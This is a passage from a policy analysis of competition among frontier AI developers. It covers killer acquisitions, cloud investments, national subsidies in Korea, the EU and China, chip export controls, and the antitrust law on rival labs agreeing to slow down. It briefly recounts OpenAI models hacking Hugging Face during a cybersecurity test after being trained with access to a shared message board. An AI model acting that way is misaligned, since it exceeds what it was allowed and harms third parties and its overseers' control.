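Blocking a deal can save a competitor, or it can discourage investors from funding the next one. A simple comparison shows which effect wins. Let *a* be the share of potential survivors that larger companies would absorb if the law allowed it, and *d* the share of start-ups that investors would refuse to fund without the prospect of such a deal. For every 100 survivors there would be if no deals happened and funding stayed the same:

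survivors if deals are allowed = 100 × (1 − *a*)

survivors if deals are blocked = 100 × (1 − *d*)

Blocking deals increases the number of developers only if *a*, the share of potential survivors that deals absorb, is larger than *d*, the share of funding that blocking deters. If *a* is 10% and *d* is 15%, blocking reduces the number of developers from 90 to 85 for every 100 potential survivors.

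The best evidence that buyers shut down competitors comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed drugs in development after one company bought another. Development was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug that would compete with the new one. They estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were "killer acquisitions", which the buyer made to stop a future competitor. These were especially common just below the deal size at which companies must notify competition authorities, which is a reason to look closely at how hiring deals are structured.

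A drug company can learn from trial records exactly which future product threatens its own, but such threats are much harder to identify among general AI models. The buyers in hiring deals also seem to have wanted the people at least as much as they wanted less competition. Google put Shazeer to work on its main model, so his skills stayed in use, although the effect on Character.AI's own research was much the same as if Google had bought the company to shut down a competitor.

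Research on start-up funding is less consistent. *Kill Zone* (2020), by Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, found that venture capital for similar start-ups fell by more than 40% in the three years after large software acquisitions by Google and Facebook. If that result held generally, blocking acquisitions might encourage investment, so *d* would be negative and enforcement would have a second benefit. But the study covers only a handful of acquisitions. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer studied several hundred purchases by the biggest technology companies and found that funding for similar start-ups rose, though only briefly. Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found that venture capital tends to increase when laws make takeovers easier.

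*d* is probably small for frontier developers. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, and its backers hoped to own part of a company worth many times that. The chance of getting some of their money back from Microsoft can't have been their main reason for investing. Ordinary application start-ups are different because their investors often hope for a sale.

Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot are the newer start-ups that got near the frontier, and it is hard to know whether Inflection would have joined them without its hiring deal. If it would have, hiring deals absorbed one potential survivor in four; otherwise they absorbed none. Inflection would more likely have run out of money, because training is expensive and a court order blocking the deal would not have funded its next model. Blocking hiring deals would probably do little harm at the frontier, but it would probably not save many developers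 there either.

### OpenAI and Anthropic without their cloud investors

Blocking the cloud partnerships would have been much riskier. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use, which Microsoft described as one of the five most powerful publicly known in the world. Few other investors would have taken that risk on a laboratory with almost nothing to sell. Without Microsoft, OpenAI would probably have reached the frontier later, if at all.

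Anthropic had more choice. It raised about $700 million in 2021 and 2022, much of it from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and had trained an early version of Claude before its partnerships with Google and Amazon began. It could therefore build a good model without Google or Amazon, but staying near the frontier without them would have been harder, because training costs kept growing and Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in late 2022. The FTC staff found that cloud providers were by far the largest source of money and compute for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

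The rest of the field fits this pattern. Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI have huge data centres of their own. Alibaba, a cloud provider, made a large investment in Moonshot, as other cloud providers did in OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the seven reached the frontier by renting compute on ordinary terms and raising money only from ordinary investors. But cloud providers also choose the most promising developers, so their money achieved less than the pattern suggests. Inflection fell behind even though Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in it.

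An authority could, however, have allowed these investments while restricting some of their terms. OpenAI gave Microsoft exclusive rights to supply its compute, while Anthropic took money from two competing cloud providers and trained on both companies' chips. Both developers reached the top of the rankings. Microsoft may have insisted on exclusivity as a condition of investing so early, but Anthropic's history suggests that a developer can reach the top without it. Limits on exclusivity, and on an investor's use of its partner's models and confidential data, would therefore carry less risk of losing a developer than a ban on the investment.

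## Subsidies, export controls and national developers

OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with cloud providers' money, and several governments hope to help domestic companies get there with public money. Governments can pay for a developer's compute, buy its products, or take a stake and share in any profits. They can also try to hold foreign developers back by denying them chips.

### South Korea's elimination contest

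In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to produce a foundation model that Koreans could train, change and run without depending on a foreign company. It chose five teams from 15 applicants. About every six months it would eliminate the weakest team and give that team's resources to the others, until two remained. The Korea Times (2025) put the initial budget at about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and researchers. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) put the total at about $350 million.

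The ministry removed two teams after the first evaluation in January 2026. NC AI came last, and the ministry disqualified Naver because its model used image and sound components from Alibaba's Qwen. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry settled its rule on foreign components only after the teams had submitted their models. Motif, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees, won a second competition for the empty place.

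In August the ministry eliminated Motif as well, although its model had by far the best test results. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives scores on Artificial Analysis' index of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The world's leading model scored 63 that month. The ministry's original goal was about 95% of the performance of leading models, or about 60 points if the index is a fair measure. Motif reached 75% of the leader's score, and the three surviving teams 49 to 59%.

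Motif lost because of how the ministry weighted the scores. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Only 25 of the 40 benchmark points came from Artificial Analysis' index (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). If the ministry converted that index proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth just 4 points, less than the 5-point gap between the best and worst teams in the user tests.

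Officials said that Motif's model was less usable than the others. Kan and colleagues object that the testers knew whose model they were using, and that vague expert criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favoured large companies. The ministry has reason to care about usability, because it wants factories and hospitals to adopt Korean AI. But it had set a capability target for the contest, and it stopped funding the team that had come closest to meeting it.

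Motif's model is still the best evidence that a small subsidy can achieve something. The ministry called it the most capable model from any country outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million. Motif had raised only $17 million. It had 768 Nvidia B200 chips, about as many as the ministry provided to each team in the first half of 2026. Motif probably could not have trained the model without the ministry's help.

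Korean officials have since decided that reaching the frontier takes far more money, concentrated in fewer companies. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in equity, possibly through a new company that brings together the country's top developers. Most of the money would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and the rest training data. Private investors would have to match the state's contribution. 박 (2026) reports in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* that the National Assembly passed an amended 2027 budget on 2 December, so the final sum may differ.

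The stated goals differ too. Nam describes the target as competing with the leading Chinese open models, while President Lee Jae Myung told parliament he wanted world-leading performance, according to Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. The cost trends described earlier suggest the Chinese models are the more realistic target. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, training a model six months behind the frontier would cost about $910 million in late 2027 and $3.2 billion in late 2028. The state's money alone would not quite pay for both runs, even before the cost of researchers, but with matching private money it would.

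The project is due to start in March 2027. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

The government also plans to act as a customer. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports a budget of 250 billion won (about $185 million) for a public chatbot that runs on Korean models and can serve 10 million people a day. The budget comes to about $18 a year for each daily user and has to cover the rent for about 2,000 chips. The companies involved will gain users and experience, but probably not much profit to spend on training.

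### Europe's gigafactories and Mistral

The European Union is paying for data centres but leaving others to choose the developer. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, according to *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that member states are contributing to the public funding of more than €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add another €20 billion.

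Much of this is still only planned. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion is committed and that the chips will be American. The US government could therefore delay a programme meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

A gigafactory could in principle support frontier training, but a European developer would need most of it for months, and the site's other customers would object. Anthropic, by comparison, rents more than 220,000 older chips at a single SpaceX site and has several other suppliers. Spreading the money over seven sites helps more countries and researchers but makes it less likely that any one developer gets enough compute to catch up.

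Mistral, the French company that came closest to the frontier in 2024, has received several kinds of public support. It trained its first model in 2023 with some help from the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy. France's public investment bank is a shareholder, and the French armed forces have agreed to use its models. Yet most of the €1.7 billion it raised in September 2025 came from the chip-equipment maker ASML. If the Korean ministry's ranking is right, no European model scored as high as Motif's by August 2026.

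Public support has probably helped Mistral survive as an independent company. A government that prefers a domestic supplier can keep buying its models even if they are well behind the leading ones, as long as they are good enough for office work. Such purchases keep a national developer in business without increasing the number of frontier developers.

### China's many funders

China's national funds, cities and state banks each decide which model companies to back, often alongside private investors, rather than selecting them through a single contest. The central government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI companies in January 2025, a few months after creating a 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) fund for chips. Cities provide smaller sums. Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of subsidies in July 2025, mostly as vouchers that companies can spend on computing.

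The cities compete to fund developers. In March 2025, for example, the Beijing developer Zhipu raised 1.8 billion yuan within a few weeks from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Having many separate funders makes it less likely that one official will eliminate the best developer by mistake, as the Korean ministry may have done. But it can also keep weak companies going and divide scarce chips among too many companies.

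The two Chinese developers that have come closest to the frontier got their initial funding mainly from outside these programmes. DeepSeek began with profits from its founder's hedge fund, and Moonshot relied on venture capital and Alibaba. Both have benefited from state spending on universities, electricity and data centres, but this is hard to count as support for any one company. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a government can create favourable conditions for developers, but much weaker evidence that it can pick which ones will succeed.

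### The budgets beside one American company's

Anthropic expects to spend about $45.8 billion on its longer-term compute contracts in the year to September 2027. At that rate, it would spend as much as the Korean contest's whole budget in about three days. The table compares each programme's public money with that year's expected spending. The dollar figure for Europe comes from ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

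| Programme | Public money | How officials choose | Best result by late 2026 | Share of Anthropic's $45.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean contest | About $350 million | Elimination by stages | 47 points against the leader's 63 in August, by a team since eliminated | Under 1% |
| Korean frontier project | $3.5 billion proposed | Applications, with matching private money | Starts in 2027 | 8% |
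| EU gigafactories | $11.4 billion planned | Tender for building sites | No site built; no European model above 47 points in August | 25% |
| China's national AI fund | $8.2 billion | Fund managers' investments | Moonshot, funded mainly by private investors, had 46 points against 58 in October | 18% |

The comparison makes the governments' spending look larger than it is, because their money has to last several years. On the other hand, Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers, and a programme that only trains models would not need that compute. Only China's total public spending on AI is on the scale of a leading American company's. Bank of America estimated that the Chinese government would put about $56 billion into AI infrastructure and equipment in 2025, though this covers the whole industry.

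Subsidies of the size in the table can therefore create competent developers behind the frontier. None has yet created a frontier developer, although that was the aim of the Korean contest and is the aim of the Korean frontier project.

### What chip controls have done to Chinese developers

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated almost as fast as the banned chips but moved data between chips more slowly. The government banned the H800 too, a year after the first ban, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, and the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case the following month. Meanwhile, the Chinese government pressed its companies to buy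 domestic chips.

Chinese developers have provided some of the best evidence that the export controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the company wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. A month later Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute.

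Domestic chips had not solved the problem by August 2025, when the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

The opposing evidence comes mostly from model performance. Moonshot's best model was only 93 days behind the leading public models in December 2026, four years after the first ban, and the lag of open-weight models has not clearly grown. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, argues that they gave Huawei a protected market and encouraged China to build a complete chip industry. The size of China's chip fund supports the second claim, although China was already subsidising chipmakers before 2022.

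These results are compatible with a severe shortage of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which could legally be sold to China for the first year of the controls, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the later, stricter rules. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and some have bought them illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

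Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers for training. Anthropic supports chip controls and competes with all three, so it has an interest in this explanation. But if it is even partly right, a short lag does not show that Chinese companies could have taken the lead with the compute they had. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a large compute shortage can leave a fairly small gap in test scores.

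No known Chinese developer has left the frontier mainly because of export controls. 01.AI gave up very large models in 2025, after free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had made it hard to recover the cost. The controls have probably kept one or two Chinese companies from joining the leaders and made it harder for all Chinese developers to serve many users. But a count of every developer less than a year behind the leaders might show no effect.

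### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also endanger a developer in its own country. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

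Losing the contract would have done Anthropic little harm, because its sales that month were running at about $14 billion a year. Hegseth's order, as he first described it, was far more dangerous because it would have barred every company doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military. If the government had enforced the order in that form, Anthropic could have lost most of its compute and several of its largest investors within months, and it could hardly have stayed at the frontier.

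The law behind the designation was much narrower. The formal notice in March concerned the use of Claude in defence contracts, and the big cloud providers went on selling Claude to their other customers. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law.

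Anthropic remained a frontier developer despite the dispute. It led the October ranking, signed the White House accord in September and raised $119.5 billion by December. The export controls that delayed its models in the summer probably affected its position more directly. But the outcome of the dispute depended on courts, the wording of a procurement law and cloud providers willing to keep a customer the government disliked. A smaller developer with one cloud supplier might not have survived the first few weeks, even if it later won in court.

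### How the price of compute affects safety

Subsidies and export controls both change what developers pay for compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how this affects their caution. The number of developers in the model is fixed, and most of the results concern two, so it cannot predict entry or exit. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

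performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

odds of safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

A developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of the total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, which cancels the prize and harms all the developers. If a developer's odds of not causing a disaster are 9 to 1, it has a 90% chance of not causing one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, *α* and *β* measure how quickly results improve with extra compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

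When the developers are identical, making compute cheaper for everyone reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β* and increases it if *θ* is smaller. Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and that a developer with safety odds of 9, or a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, quadruples its compute for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles, and its safety odds are multiplied by 4^(0.5 − 0.5*θ*). If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7, which is a 93% chance of avoiding a disaster. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to 4.5, which is an 82% chance. Competition stops the developers from moving enough compute to safety to prevent this fall.

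Unless *θ* is low, a small subsidy for one developer makes disaster more likely, much as cheaper compute for everyone does. A very large subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete. With *β* at 0.5, a developer that uses 100 times as much compute for performance as its only rival has a 91% chance of winning. Doubling that compute again would raise the chance only to 93%, so the developer gains more by spending the extra compute on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that values more capable AI for its own sake would keep putting extra compute into performance.

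Jensen and colleagues also asked which of two developers to subsidise when one is more productive. If more capable systems are much harder to make safe, which they think is probably the more likely case, subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising the follower, because a follower that catches up puts pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety. When this trade-off is very steep, a moderate subsidy for either developer is worse than none. When it is weak, as it may be for self-driving cars that nobody will buy unless they are safe, subsidising the follower can be the better choice.

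Subsidising the more careful developer is not always safer. If one developer wrongly thinks safety takes almost no effort, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise its rival. But if the difference between them is modest, or if the careful developer just fears disaster more, the subsidy can backfire because the other developer takes more risks to keep up. These results come from solving the model for many chosen parameter values, and nobody has measured *θ* for frontier AI.

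### Paying for entry or paying for safety

Korea and the EU want to help companies that are behind. In this model, a government concerned only with safety would often support the leader or nobody instead. Export controls follow this safety logic, since they raise the price of compute for followers. Subsidies and export controls conflict most when capable systems are hard to make safe and the subsidy is large enough for a follower to catch up with the leaders.

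So far the entry subsidies have been too small to produce a rival to the leading developers. A Korean team whose model scores half as high as the leader's gives Anthropic or OpenAI no reason to shorten their tests, but it may still give Korean hospitals and ministries an alternative supplier. If the $3.5 billion project worked as President Lee hopes, it would provide a much better alternative and also add a rival to the race.

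Subsidizing safety directly is difficult because developers can use the same chips for safety or performance. A developer that receives 1,000 free chips for safety research can move 1,000 of its own chips from safety to performance and do no more safety research than before. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers commit to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. Korea could add such a commitment to its contest, since the ministry already evaluates every team before handing out more chips and has praised LG's model for its reliability and risk management. But a safety condition only restrains companies that want the subsidy, and the leading developers can pay for their own compute.

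## Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Developers that do not need a government's money could still promise one another to be careful. Gan's common rule, which would slow every developer equally, could be such a promise. But the antitrust law that stops rivals from fixing prices may also forbid these promises. Hua and Belfield described this conflict in *AI & Antitrust* several years before leading developers began calling for a slowdown.

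### How US courts sort agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company that slows down on its own does not break it, even if it hopes rivals will follow. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must point to facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough.

Courts treat some agreements, including most limits on output, as illegal "per se", which means they condemn them almost automatically, without considering the reasons for them. Under the "rule of reason", a court instead weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to limits on output. They may do so if judges have little experience of that kind of arrangement, or if the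 product could not exist without some agreement between rivals. A sports league, for example, cannot sell matches unless its teams agree on the rules.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies may argue that an agreement improves competition, for instance by giving customers better information, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry.

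In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But the engineers could have made much the same argument, since few of the people who cross a bridge hired its engineer. Developers would probably have to rely on the size of the danger, and no court has said how large a danger would have to be to justify an agreement.

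Losing a case is expensive because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose that 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and that an illegal slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Together they lose $240 million a year, and the award is $720 million for each year of losses. Each company in the agreement can be liable for the full award. Customers and state governments can sue even if the federal agencies approve of the agreement, so a sympathetic administration offers only limited protection.

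### Four safety agreements, from least to most risky

Sharing test results is the safest agreement that developers have discussed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased ones. That fear has some basis, because results from an unreleased model can reveal what a rival will sell and when. A developer that learns its rival is six months behind has less reason to hurry or cut prices. An outside tester could reduce this risk by reporting only the dangerous behaviour it found.

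Congress has already protected some exchanges of this kind. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about computer attacks without breaking antitrust law. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might qualify, but would prefer an explicit rule. An article in the online law and policy journal Just Security argues that antitrust fears have deterred American developers from responding jointly to rivals that train models on their outputs.

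Joint safety standards carry more risk because they can exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipes at a fire-safety association's meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and the Supreme Court held that one of the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. An AI standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would similarly exclude every open-weight model, however well the model performed in other tests.

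The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge the work of standards organisations under the rule of reason. Joint research can also qualify for this treatment, and companies that notify the government of a joint venture can limit any damages to actual losses. In the example above, that would reduce the award from $720 million to $240 million. But an agreement on standards must not extend to prices. Felstead warns that if developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research, a court could treat the agreement as ordinary price-fixing.

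A common release threshold goes further, because it can keep products off the market. Developers might agree, for example, not to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon until they had added adequate safeguards. Felstead assesses a similar scheme by two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. The antitrust risk depends on who promises what:

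| Version | What developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause if its own or a rival's model fails | Substantial, though an independent auditor helps the argument for the rule of reason |
| Contract between developers | Each promises the others to pause | High; a court could find it illegal per se |
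| Legal requirement | Nothing to each other; all obey a law | None |

The auditor does not remove the problem, because one developer's failed test still stops another from selling its product. Each developer could instead promise to pause only when its own model fails. That would be easier to defend in court, but a developer whose model failed would have to stop while its rivals kept working on similar models. More generally, Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

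A limit on the pace of research is the riskiest of the four. It would apply whether or not any particular model had failed a test, so developers would struggle to describe it as a product standard. The research act would not protect it either, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Developers could reply that research is not output and that judges have never seen such an agreement between AI companies. The second point might at least lead a court to use the rule of reason.

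Competition authorities have challenged past agreements between rivals to hold back technology, which is a discouraging precedent for an AI slowdown. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI slowdown would aim to keep dangerous products from the public, whereas those agreements held back safer ones, but a US court applying the per se rule would not consider that difference.

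### How the 2026 dispute developed

Federal agencies were already reconsidering the rules on collaboration when developers asked for a slowdown. They had withdrawn their old guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. In February 2026, ProMarket reports, they opened a joint inquiry into new ones. In June, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way everyone could verify.

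In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Public concern then grew after a security incident at OpenAI. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months trained models with access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

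On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace of improvement. He wrote that progress had been extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He asked the government to mediate between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day, according to the complaint that followed. Two days later Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

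Officials were much less receptive. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

Outside government, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing was dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, so a slowdown that preserved the current order would suit the company even if its chief executive sincerely feared a catastrophe.

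Some senators had been more willing to help than the public debate suggested. On 17 September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) revealed that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators working on wider legislation, the AI safety bill most likely to pass, could not agree on how far it should go. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill of their own, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

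The White House accord of 29 September gave government backing to a milder form of cooperation. Its six signatories, including all four companies whose chiefs had spoken in favour of slowing down, accepted safety audits but no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the accord would not slow the race. The lack of a limit also makes the accord fairly safe under antitrust law. Government approval alone would not have protected an agreement on speed. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the price-fixing convictions of oil companies that said federal officials had known about and approved their scheme.

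In October, the Trump administration firmly rejected AI companies' bid for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for the exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for conversations. Developers could use that waiver to compare test results, but they would need much more protection to limit their research together.

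Amodei returned to the subject in November with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own development, and pacing the frontier more generally. Legislation and voluntary steps both avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company may obey a law or act alone. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted an exemption or a speed limit.

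### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains their argument that rivals that agree to improve their products more slowly give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down without an exemption from Congress, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking for an exemption.

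Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public statements. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They say his request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

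Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, but the reported remarks leave out most of the terms an agreement would need, including a speed, a start date and a penalty. Altman welcomed a "federal framework", which is a request for government action, and US law generally protects companies that lobby together. Lehane's statement may be the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes joint work that had already begun. But that work could have been on safety tests, and Lehane did not include xAI.

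The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Frontier models kept improving after September. The plaintiffs could argue that the models would have improved more without the agreement, but they would need a way to estimate how much more. No ruling on these questions was public by early December.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation. The companies' lawyers now know that a friendly reply to a rival's essay can lead to a lawsuit within a week. Executives may therefore say less in public, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether their private talks are about safety.

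### Exemption, guidance or supervision

Felstead proposes a narrow exemption, under which Congress could amend the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. The exemption would suit a release threshold better than Gan's common rule, which would apply for years without any particular model triggering it.

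For *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat developers that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most did not want Congress to exempt such agreements from antitrust law. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent feared that companies would use safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, as other industries have done. Another thought developers had already shown they could not be trusted to protect the public and preferred regulation in advance.

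The respondents disagreed about whether an agency may weigh safety at all. One cited the engineers' case and warned that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, other social goals may be used to excuse it too. That respondent still favoured guidance, because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one respondent was open to a formal exemption and argued that explicit coordination without clear rules would put the law on a slippery slope.

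Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months. ProMarket replies that the department worked much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it cleared joint efforts by medical suppliers. But those companies wanted to produce and distribute more, while developers planning a pause want to produce less. A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the Buist case.

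Hanley and Rao, of the Open Markets Institute, intend their plan for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Supervised talks could work well for test results and technical standards, since an official or independent chair could keep prices and release dates off the agenda. They would be much less useful for a slowdown, because the participants would still be making an agreement, and the oil companies' case shows that a supervisor's approval does not make an agreement legal.

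Guidance and supervised talks seem enough for the two less risky kinds of agreement, but neither can safely authorise a binding limit on research while the engineers' case stands. Developers that want such a limit need Congress to impose or permit it, and the administration has opposed permitting it.

### Agreements among three, five or ten

If Congress allowed such an agreement, the number of developers would affect whether it lasted. Economists have studied the problem mainly through cartels, whose members also promise to hold back and can profit from cheating. Suppose that *n* companies share a profit equally. A cheater takes the whole profit until the others notice after *t* years, and nobody earns anything after that. If each company values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, keeping the agreement pays only if

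0.9^*t* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

A larger group has to catch cheaters sooner, because each member gives up a larger share by complying. The table also shows the probability that every company would comply for a year if each had an independent 95% chance of doing so.

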